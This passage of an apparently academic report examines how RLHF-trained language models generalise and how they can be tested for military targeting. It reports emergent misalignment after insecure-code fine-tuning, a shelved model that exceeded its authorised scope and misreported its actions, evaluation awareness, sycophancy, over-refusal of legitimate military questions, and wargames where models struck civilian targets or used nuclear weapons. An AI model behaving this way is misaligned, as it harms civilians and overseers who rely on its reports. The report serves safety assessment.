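There is, however, evidence that RLHF models often do better on new prompts than models trained in other ways. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model only imitates example answers. They started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and had GPT-4 judge the outputs against reference answers.

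In one test, models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles. RLHF models scored higher than SFT models on both, and all the models' scores fell by about the same amount on news. In a second test, models trained to follow instructions faced a harder set in which each instruction had several steps. RLHF's score dropped much less than SFT's on this set, but the drops were similar on an easier set of new instructions. Kirk and his co-authors call the overall results mixed once they control for performance on familiar inputs.

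The reward model also transferred well to news articles. It predicted human preferences with 71.6% accuracy on news, compared with 75.8% on Reddit posts, even though people agreed with each other less about news. This is good evidence that reward models need not fail as soon as the subject changes. But a good summary of a news article is much like a good summary of a Reddit post, and no adversary chose the articles to mislead the model.

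RLHF improved scores but made the outputs less varied. When the team sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 texts, the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Raising the KL penalty reduced the variety further. Less varied outputs could make it harder to detect a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. An RLHF model may give the same answer 16 times because training has narrowed its outputs, even if the evidence doesn't settle the question.

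Since then, researchers have argued about whether reinforcement learning itself makes models generalise. The argument is mostly about reasoning tasks such as mathematics, so it bears on RLHF only indirectly. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that SFT quickly adds specialised internal features, while reinforcement learning largely preserves those of the base model. Disabling a small set of these features made the reinforcement-learned model worse, and amplifying them in the base model improved its performance on unseen tasks.

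Other work attributes much of the difference to how earlier researchers ran the comparisons. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) lists short training, uneven answers in the data and small base models among the confounding factors. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that SFT with suitable data can equal or beat reinforcement learning, and *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found the same with a carefully mixed dataset and an equal budget of generated answers. If these findings are right, an assessor can infer little about generalisation from the training method without also knowing the data. For a commercial model in a classified system, the data is usually harder to find out about than the method.

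In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a generalisation bound that shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves it. They assume that the reward is a linear function of certain features and that the data covers those features. In results of this kind, "generalisation" means going from a sample to the distribution that produced it, so the bound does not extend to a war, where the distribution is different.

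### Calibration and sycophancy

A model is calibrated if its stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), pretrained models are often well calibrated, but RLHF models may lose this calibration because their probabilities shift towards the more likely answers.

Suppose the starting model reads an ambiguous report and gives "rocket launcher" 60% and "fuel truck" 40%, and that on reports like this the vehicle really is a launcher 60% of the time. Suppose also that raters like firm answers, and the reward model has learned to add one point for naming the more likely option. With $\beta=0.5$, the exact solution raises the odds of "launcher" from 1.5 to about 11, a probability of 92%, although the vehicle is still a launcher only 60% of the time.

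RLHF can also reduce made-up answers when raters notice and penalise them. InstructGPT, for example, invented content about half as often as GPT-3 did. Raters cannot do this when they cannot check the answer. A contractor can see when a summary adds a fact that is not in the article, but can seldom tell whether an unfamiliar building is a barracks.

The mechanism already described is enough to produce sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's mistaken belief instead of giving accurate information. If, in the same example, an officer adds that he thinks the vehicle is a fuel truck, and the reward model has learned to give one point for agreeing with the user, "fuel truck" rises from 40% to 83%. The arithmetic shows only the direction of the effect, because its size depends on how strongly raters favoured agreement. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*,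 by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia. In targeting, sycophancy would weaken the model in the cases where a second opinion is useful. A record that already lists a site as a military facility may affect the model much as the officer's opinion does.

### Fine-tuning as a source of shift

Fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour well beyond that subject. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. When asked harmless questions unrelated to code, it also sometimes gave violent advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with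 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and his co-authors infer that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content. In another control, a model fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code model, by contrast, typically still refused explicit harmful requests, so a tester who checked only refusals would have missed its misalignment.

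Other teams reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. The teams disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model already contains patterns of internal activity that correspond to villainous characters, and fine-tuning strengthens them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing these patterns during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced rates of up to 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues also switched the behaviour on and off in four open models by changing individual features.

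In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject explanations based on personas. They measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the base model's internal representation. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, and was close to zero for models without the fine-tuning. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as presenting advice as code, cut misalignment by about half on average. A direction in the model's activity that was supposed to represent misalignment in general did not carry over from one model to another. When the team took the direction found in an insecure-code model and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the medical-advice model became more misaligned.

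The interventions are stronger evidence about causes than the correlation of −0.73, which comes from the best-fitting layer of each network. But the distance measure is more useful to an assessor because it gives a prediction before any fine-tuning. It also agrees with Betley and colleagues' finding that asking for answers in a Python template raised the rate of misaligned answers in all their insecure-code models, including some that had seemed unaffected. Tests in conversational English could therefore miss a problem that appears when the prompt looks like the fine-tuning data, which for a targeting model might be structured target records.

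*EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presents a military-tuned model that runs on small devices without a network connection. The experiments on misalignment used training data that was harmful by design, which accurate military manuals are not, so they do not show that such models are dangerous. Vetter and his co-authors also found that synthetic questions and answers made from human-written web documents about villains and domination reliably caused misalignment, but the documents themselves did not. This gives some reason to expect less trouble from training on doctrine as written than from training on machine-made exercises that contain subtle errors, though the particular model would still need to be tested.

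Developers of military models often want to change the refusals themselves. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) found that public and military models refused up to 98.2% of legitimate military questions. Altering a military-tuned model to refuse less raised its answer rate by 66.5 percentage points and lowered its scores on other military tasks by an average of 2%. This helps an officer who needs an answer quickly, but the 2% measures only the model's skill at those tasks, not whether it still refuses to help plan an unlawful attack. The paper's stated goal for closed military models is zero refusals. A model that reached it would no longer refuse unlawful requests, which is one of the four behaviours to preserve, and any check on those requests would have to come from outside the model.

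### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In a recent commercial case, one behaviour got worse while others improved. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model could exceed its authorised scope and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work to the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in some tests the model carried on without asking permission, or used external tools when that was unsafe.

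The model was also better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less likely to give up on them. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A targeting model that pushes past obstacles to finish a task could treat a list of protected sites as another obstacle.

The press accounts give no failure rates, so we can't compare the model with any other on this point. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI has not yet established what caused the regression, so nobody can yet attribute it to RLHF. The case counts in favour of testing, since OpenAI found the problem before release, but it did so with tests aimed at that behaviour. A customer who assumed that a newer and more capable model would keep its predecessor's restraint would have been wrong.

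### Training against a chosen set of shifts

Distributionally robust preference training tries to deal with shift during training. Instead of minimising the average loss on the preference data, it minimises the worst average loss over a set of distributions near the data:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{Q:\ \mathrm{dist}(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\pi,z)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the training data, $z$ is one preference example (a prompt, two answers and the choice between them), $\ell$ is the loss on that example, and $\rho$ is the radius of the set, which the developer chooses. If the model's worst-case loss inside the set is 0.5, its loss on any distribution in the set is at most 0.5. Ordinary RLHF gives no such guarantee about new conditions.

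The conditions that distributionally robust training covers depend on which data may change and how the developer measures the change. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lets the prompts change and measures the change by total variation, so a radius of 0.1 allows up to a tenth of the prompts to be different. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets prompts, answers and choices all change. It uses either KL divergence or Wasserstein distance, which measures how many examples must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) protects only against noise and shifts in people's choices and assumes that the prompts and answers are reliable. *TPO* (2026) proposes a method that handles changes in user groups, prompts and preferences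 together, which, according to the paper, no earlier method does.

A set based on KL divergence contains only reweightings of the training distribution. Any distribution that includes a prompt with zero probability in training is infinitely far away, so no finite radius includes it. The radius also limits how much the shares of known prompts can change. Suppose 1% of the training examples involve civilian buildings in military use. A radius of 0.1 covers a rise to about 8%. If the share in the field is 20%, the divergence is about 0.43, and the guarantee no longer applies.

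Wasserstein distance allows new prompts if they are close to old ones, but someone has to define "close". *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the chosen measure of closeness may not match what people consider similar. "The building is a school" and "the building was a school" are nearly the same by most measures of text similarity. A method that treats them as close would train the model to prefer the same answer for both.

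The theorems also apply to models simpler than a deployed one. Sahu and Wells prove that the squared error in the estimated parameters shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is now the number of parameters and $n$ the number of examples. This matches ordinary RLHF under favourable conditions and improves on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ of earlier robust methods. The proof assumes linear rewards, adequate coverage and a log-linear policy, in which fixed features of the prompt and answer determine the probability of each answer, whereas a large language model learns its features during training. In their experiments, the method still beat earlier ones on mixtures of preferences that were not in its training data, so the idea is useful even where the proof does not strictly apply.

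If a developer makes the set of distributions very large to cover unforeseen shifts, the model becomes more cautious and its average performance can fall. A large enough set includes distributions in which every preference is reversed, as some might be when the rules of engagement change. No model can satisfy both the original preferences and their opposites. Under the DPO loss, the best worst-case choice is then to leave every pair of answers exactly as the starting model ranked them, so the preference training has no effect.

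## Testing language models on military decisions

RLHF training does not determine how a model behaves in a new setting, so anyone who wants to deploy one has to measure its behaviour. The published tests put a model in an invented crisis or ask it about military rules, and record its choices. One run in which a model proposes striking a hospital is enough to show that it can, but a hundred runs without such a proposal don't rule out one later.

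### How a test is built

A tester has to choose a scenario, a set of options, a number of runs, a scoring rule and a reference answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios in which a government must decide on nuclear policy. Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios without naming countries, so the team could pose the same crisis to a model advising the United States, Pakistan or North Korea. The team then filled in the countries and added framing sentences, some of which raised the pressure, to produce 9,514 prompts.

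In the scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Fixed options make answers easy to count, but they leave out other responses a human adviser might give, such as a request for more information. When the team added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and 39% of answers on other topics. The order of the options can also affect which one a model picks. In the arms control scenarios, which had only two options, Llama 4 Maverick picked the second one listed 65% of the time. The team shuffled the order on every run to limit this effect.

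Testers repeat each question because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Jensen and his co-authors collected 380,560 answers, but only five from each model on each question. If a model picks a nuclear option 20% of the time on some question, there is a 33% chance that it will not do so in any of five runs.

The rule for scoring models' answers also involves judgments. In an earlier wargame, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave each de-escalating action −2 points, each violent escalation 28 and each nuclear escalation 60. On that scale, 30 de-escalating actions cancel out one nuclear escalation. They therefore also reported how often models chose each type of action. An assessor needs those frequencies more than the total score.

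The hardest part of designing these tests is choosing the reference answer. Jensen and his team had none because experts disagree about nuclear policy, so their results show how models differ but not which is right. Other testers have based the reference on the text of a regulation, the answers of human experts, or a category of action that no lawful adviser should propose.

### Strikes on civilian targets in simulated conflict

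In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) chose the last of these. He adapted Rivera's wargame to an air conflict among six invented nations. One model controlled all six for 14 turns, and each nation could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. A separate language model summarised the consequences before the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

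The list included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or a power station. A strike on a civilian target counted as a breach of distinction, the legal rule that forces may attack only military objectives. A dual-use strike can be lawful but needs careful review. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use strike a casualty value, the average number of civilian deaths in three real attacks on similar targets. These values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

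| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a civilian strike | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

With six nations and three actions a turn, a simulation contains at most 252 actions, so civilian strikes were a small share even of LLaMA-3.1's actions, though they appeared in most of its runs. LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than either of the other models to strike a civilian target at least once. The models did not differ reliably in dual-use strikes.

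Changing the region had no detectable effect on civilian strikes. It did affect some dual-use strikes, with Gemini-2.5 choosing 1.8 times as many in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. These results give little reassurance about how the models would behave in a new theatre. Each model had only ten runs per region, so even a difference between five runs with a breach and two would not be statistically significant. Drinkall also changed only the region named in the scenario, whereas a real change of theatre alters much more.

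The average casualty value rose during the simulations for all three models, which a test of single questions could not have revealed. The rise may come from the length of the exchange or from the worsening crisis, and the experiment does not separate the two. Drinkall also did not test other wordings of the prompt. He warns that the list of actions may have encouraged aggression, since half of them were strikes.

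A more serious limit for targeting is that every option carried a correct label. If a model never selects "refugee camp", this shows that it avoids targets labelled as civilian, but not that it would flag a wrong label like the one on the school at Minab. Drinkall also used off-the-shelf models acting as governments, and he does not claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave.

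### Knowing the rules and applying them

If a test is based on written rules, its answers can be marked right or wrong. For *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) took passages from three US documents: the Defense Department's law of war manual, Marine Corps teaching material on rules of engagement, and the department's ethics regulation. They had Claude, GPT and Gemini models turn the passages into multiple-choice questions with three options, then checked the questions by hand and kept 519. They presented the work at a military communications conference in May 2026. They report testing 21 models in the text, but the results table lists 20.

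Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The team found models more reliable at identifying facts in a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values or applying proportionality, the rule that civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Even strong models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. The paper gives no separate accuracy figures for facts and values, so the size of the gap is unknown.

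The multiple-choice format may hide part of this weakness. One published question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct option restates the proportionality rule, while the others say that any civilian death forbids the attack or that no restriction applies. A model can choose correctly without judging whether 15 deaths are excessive for that target, as a commander would have to. Another published question asks how an ethics official should handle an enquiry about a senior officer's financial disclosure form, so the overall score also includes skills unrelated to targeting.

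GPT-4o tied for the highest score on these questions, yet it selected civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The two teams may have used different releases of the model, and their tasks differ in many ways. Still, a high score on questions about the law of war is weak evidence that a model will follow that law through a long series of decisions.

Johns and colleagues also counted refusals, treating each one as a failure because all their questions concern lawful conduct. Six models refused at least once: Qwen 3 Next 80B refused nine questions (1.7%), DeepSeek R1 seven, LLaMA 3 8B and Claude 4.5 Haiku six each, Claude 3.5 Haiku three, and LLaMA 4 17B two. Phrases such as "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some refusals, and Qwen refused questions about neutral states. The team counted any answer that did not match one of the three options as a refusal, so the totals could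 include badly formatted answers.

These rates are far below the 98.2% that another team reported for some models on legitimate military questions. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. Johns and her co-authors reviewed theirs to avoid violent content, and answering a multiple-choice question about a rule involves much less than planning an attack. A refusal rate therefore depends on the requests as well as the model, so a buyer who expects officers to ask for strike plans needs a test made of such requests.

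A low refusal rate on lawful questions also does not show that a model refuses unlawful ones, because a model that never refuses anything gets a perfect score on the lawful set. Drinkall describes work by Mavi and colleagues (2025), who gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted how often they refused. An assessor needs both counts. ARMOR also uses only one wording for each question and includes no sensor uncertainty, enemy deception or time pressure.

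### Escalation and deadlines

Work on escalation gives the clearest comparison between models with and without RLHF. Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run a nation for 14 turns, with ten simulations for each of five models in three scenarios. All the models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Nuclear strikes made up about 7% of actions by GPT-4-Base, which was not trained with RLHF, and at most 0.21% of actions by each of the other four models, which were all trained with variants of RLHF. The gap is evidence in favour of RLHF, but the base model was also worse at following instructions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of safety training. The models tested are also now several generations old.

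Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed when the scenario did. The experts' answers are a useful comparison, but the experts had not fought such a war, so agreement with them would not prove that a recommendation was sound.

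Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models and compared games with and without a deadline. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale where 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is full strategic war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

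In the nine games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. Its highest score per game had a median of 175, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of games. In the 12 games with a deadline, it won six of eight against other models, its median rose to 900, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Claude's median stayed at about 850 in both conditions. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing.

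Payne suggests that RLHF gives GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that a deadline can overcome. Some of its restraint survived even in its two most extreme games, where it chose scores of 725 and 950 before a rule that simulates accidents raised both to 1,000. He says nobody outside OpenAI can prove that RLHF is the cause. The role of the deadline is also uncertain, because Payne did not run each scenario both with and without one. The scenarios with deadlines also included the fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival, either of which could encourage escalation.

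A deadline in a story also differs from time pressure in a targeting cell. The model is told that the game ends at turn 15, but this doesn't cut its computing time, make it work before all the data has arrived, or leave staff only minutes to check its output. The result is a good reason to test a targeting model with urgent wording, but it doesn't measure how well the model and its users perform when they are rushed.

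An assessor would get very different views of GPT-5.2 from the nuclear benchmark and from Payne's games. In the benchmark, every model, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers about escalation, but GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games. Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. If turns are independent, a 2% chance on each of 16 turns gives about a 28% chance over a game. The rest may come from playing against an opponent, having a game to win, or the way past moves build up.

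### Rewording and repeating the question

A staff officer will not phrase a request exactly as a tester did. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, measured how much a model's advice changes when the situation does not. They asked five models to advise a president in a crisis over the Taiwan Strait, in their own words, and collected 20 answers to the same prompt. For each pair of answers they computed $B$, a score for similarity of meaning that runs from about 0 to 1. The inconsistency score is the average of $1-B$ over all 190 pairs:

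$$I=\frac{1}{190}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-B(a_i,a_j)\big)$$

To interpret the scores, the researchers altered other texts in known ways. Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance. All five models gave answers that differed in substance, even after the researchers removed the countries' names.

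Those answers came from a model with its temperature set to 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and at zero the model always takes the most likely next token. When the team set it to zero and rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning, most models' answers could vary more than they had through chance alone. A model at zero temperature can therefore look stable in a test that repeats the same prompt, yet give different advice to users who word the same question differently. The score measures how much answers differ, not how good they are, and two different plans can both be sensible. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024.

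Newer models still answer inconsistently. In the nuclear benchmark, models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the prompts about escalation, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Changing the country that the model advised had a larger effect than adding sentences about danger. Averaged over all models, the share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share significantly for three of the eight models, by up to 8.3 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be appropriate because their nuclear doctrines differ, but the benchmark has no correct answers to check this against.

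A consistent model can still be unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. For a targeting model, testers would have to measure both consistency and safety on the system as staff use it, with its own instructions, documents and tools, because each of these can change the answers. Jensen and colleagues say their results hold only for the versions they tested.

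### Evaluation awareness

All these tests rely on a model acting the same way in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, becomes a problem when the model then acts differently. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training may have rewarded careful answers to prompts that look like exams, much as the fine-tuned model "Alice" learned to answer or refuse according to a label on the question.

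Suppose, using invented figures, that a model refuses 99% of unlawful requests when it recognises a test and 80% when it does not. If it recognises nine test prompts in ten, its measured refusal rate is about 97%. If it mistakes one field request in ten for a test, its refusal rate in the field is about 82%. Adding more test questions of the same kind would only confirm the 97%, not reveal the lower rate in the field.

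Rivera and his co-authors told their models that actions would have real consequences and did not tell them that they were in a simulation. But the prompts named the nations after colours and listed 27 permitted actions, which few real documents do. ARMOR's questions, with three lettered options and phrases such as "according to doctrine", look even more like an exam. None of these studies reports how often its models recognised a test, so the size of any effect on their results is unknown.

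One way to measure how well a model recognizes tests is to show it records from both tests and ordinary use, and ask it to rate how likely each is to be from a test. The score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50% and perfect recognition 100%. Real targeting records are classified, and a score from office work or programming may not carry over to targeting. Even if a model can tell tests from real use when asked, it may not use that ability otherwise.

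A more direct method is to run the same scenario twice, once with the signs of a test and once in the format of real target records, and compare the model's choices. A difference alone does not prove evaluation awareness, because ordinary rewording also changes answers. The tester therefore also needs to try several neutral rewordings. Only a change clearly larger than those rewordings cause suggests that the model is responding to the signs of a test.

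## Calculating what a passed test shows

Suppose a targeting model makes no errors in a test of 3,000 cases. Its error rate could still be above zero, because a model that errs on average once in 5,000 cases has a 55% chance of the same result. A short calculation gives the highest error rate that remains plausible after such a test, but it assumes that the test cases are independent of each other and represent the cases met in use. Both assumptions are likely to fail in a war.

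### The rule of three

If a model errs on each case with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance of $n$ cases without an error is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% confidence limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds for small $p$, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. Here, 95% confidence means that software with a failure rate worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This is the classical meaning, which Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It differs from a 95% probability that the model's failure rate is within the limit, which would also depend on what one had reason to believe before the test.

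The last column below uses 5,000 outputs a day, the capacity that Manson reported for Maven with language models, and assumes one output per candidate target.

| Cases without an error | 95% limit on the error rate | Errors a day still compatible with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 570,000 | about 0.0005% | one in 38 days |

The last row shows what would be needed to support a claim of at most one expected error in a campaign as long as the one against Iran. These figures are upper limits, so the true number of errors may be lower. One error in 3,000 cases raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

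The count applies to each behaviour separately. If 1% of the 3,000 cases are unlawful requests and the model refuses them all, the tester has 30 trials of refusal, and the upper limit on the rate of wrongful compliance is about 10%.

Running 30,000 prompts takes little compute, but someone has to establish the correct answer to each one independently of the records the model reads. If that takes an analyst 20 minutes per case, the full set takes 10,000 hours, more than a year's work for five people.

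### Correlated errors and new versions

Errors often come in clusters, because one weakness in a system affects many similar inputs. Salako and Zhao describe this with two numbers: $x$, the overall failure rate, and $\lambda$, the probability that a failure on one test follows a failure on the test before. When $\lambda=x$, the tests are independent. The chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

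For small $x$ and a long test, the 95% limit is roughly $3/(n(1-\lambda))$. With $\lambda=0.9$, 3,000 clean tests support a limit of 1%, instead of the 0.1% they would support with $\lambda=0$. When $\lambda=1$, the chance of a clean run is $1-x$ however long the test is, so tests after the first add no information.

Testers can overcount independent trials without noticing. Suppose they write ten differently worded reports about each of 300 sites. If the model's errors depend mainly on what the database holds about a site, the model will usually get all ten reports about that site right or all ten wrong. The test then effectively contains 300 independent trials rather than 3,000, and the upper limit it sets on the error rate is 1%.

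Clean trials are evidence only about the model version that produced them, so the count also starts again when the model changes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made this point about repairs to ordinary software. A bad repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit on the harm it might do. The only way they could see to gain confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. Replacing a language model changes far more than a repair does. Under the Pentagon's strategy of adopting frontier models within 30 days of release, testers would have to complete 1,000 verified trials a day to reach 30,000 for each new model.

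### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aircraft controls have to meet much stricter limits than those in the table. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once would still take 114 years.

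Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. A system needs far less testing if it receives inputs rarely and testers can run it much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.32 years for a system that receives one input a day, compared with a million years for one that receives ten inputs a second. A language model partly fits this exception, because testers can run thousands of prompts in parallel. But the main constraint for targeting is determining whether each answer is correct, which, as they also pointed out, often takes longer than producing it.

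Testing a system and fixing its faults improves reliability more slowly as the work goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers repaired faults as they found them. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the mean time to the next failure, estimated with a reliability model, was about 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was about 1,054. The total running time had grown nearly 12 times, but the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than four times, because the faults that cause failures most often are found first.

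Another possible way around the problem is to run several systems and let them vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently of each other, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm the independence without observing the joint failures, which takes as long as testing one extremely reliable system. They also cite an experiment at lower reliability, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found joint failures much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when separate teams write the versions, because some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same could happen if the Pentagon compared the answers of its eight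 vendors' models.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what one should expect after a clean test if one starts with no knowledge of the failure rate. With $t_0$ the length of the clean run, the probability of getting through a further period $t$ without a failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has passed a test without failure therefore has an even chance of running for the same number of hours again without one. Similarly, after 3,000 trials without an error, the chance of getting through the first 5,000 outputs in use without an error is 37.5%. Stronger conclusions require strong beliefs about the system's reliability before the test, and a developer's record seldom justifies such beliefs. If a vendor's last eight models all met a requirement, the same kind of calculation gives a 90% chance that the ninth will, provided that it is like the other eight.

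### Later Bayesian replies

Bayesian methods combine test results with earlier evidence, which could in principle reduce the number of tests needed. However, they require a prior, a probability distribution that describes an assessor's beliefs before testing, and few people can justify a complete one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The assessor then calculates the result using the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

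Salako and Zhao used the approach to allow for doubt that test results are independent, with a nuclear protection system as their example. One of their imagined assessors starts with 63% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Suppose this assessor also sees a 5% chance that failures cluster and a 5% chance that they are more evenly spread than independent failures would be. After 30,000 clean tests, the usual calculation raises the confidence to 98%, while their formula gives about 82%. After 300,000, the usual calculation gives practically 100%, while the figure from their formula drops to about 39%.

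The drop occurs because a system with independent errors and a failure rate just below one in 10,000 would probably have failed at least once in 300,000 tests, while a much worse system whose failures all cluster could still have passed. A very long clean record therefore starts to count as evidence for the worse system. Salako and Zhao mention practical causes of such a record, including tests that are too easy and an incorrect answer key. The result depends on a deliberately pessimistic prior. Their preliminary results suggest that the two calculations agree much better if the assessor can give some probability to the software having no faults. This helps with small, carefully verified programs, but nobody has grounds to believe that a large language model has no faults.

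Evidence about an old system can also count towards its replacement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, suppose that the old system's failure rate is known to be $p_A$ and that the assessor has confidence $c$ that the new one is no worse. Before any test of the new system, its expected failure rate is then at most

$$1-(1-p_A)\,c$$

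If the old model erred on 0.1% of cases and the assessor is 95% confident that the new one is at least as good, the upper limit on the new model's chance of error is 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% doubt, because a worse model could fail every time. The formula also assumes that the task and environment have not changed. Even an assessor who is certain of an improvement should not reuse the old system's probability distribution as the prior for the new one, because Littlewood and his co-authors show that doing so is optimistic.

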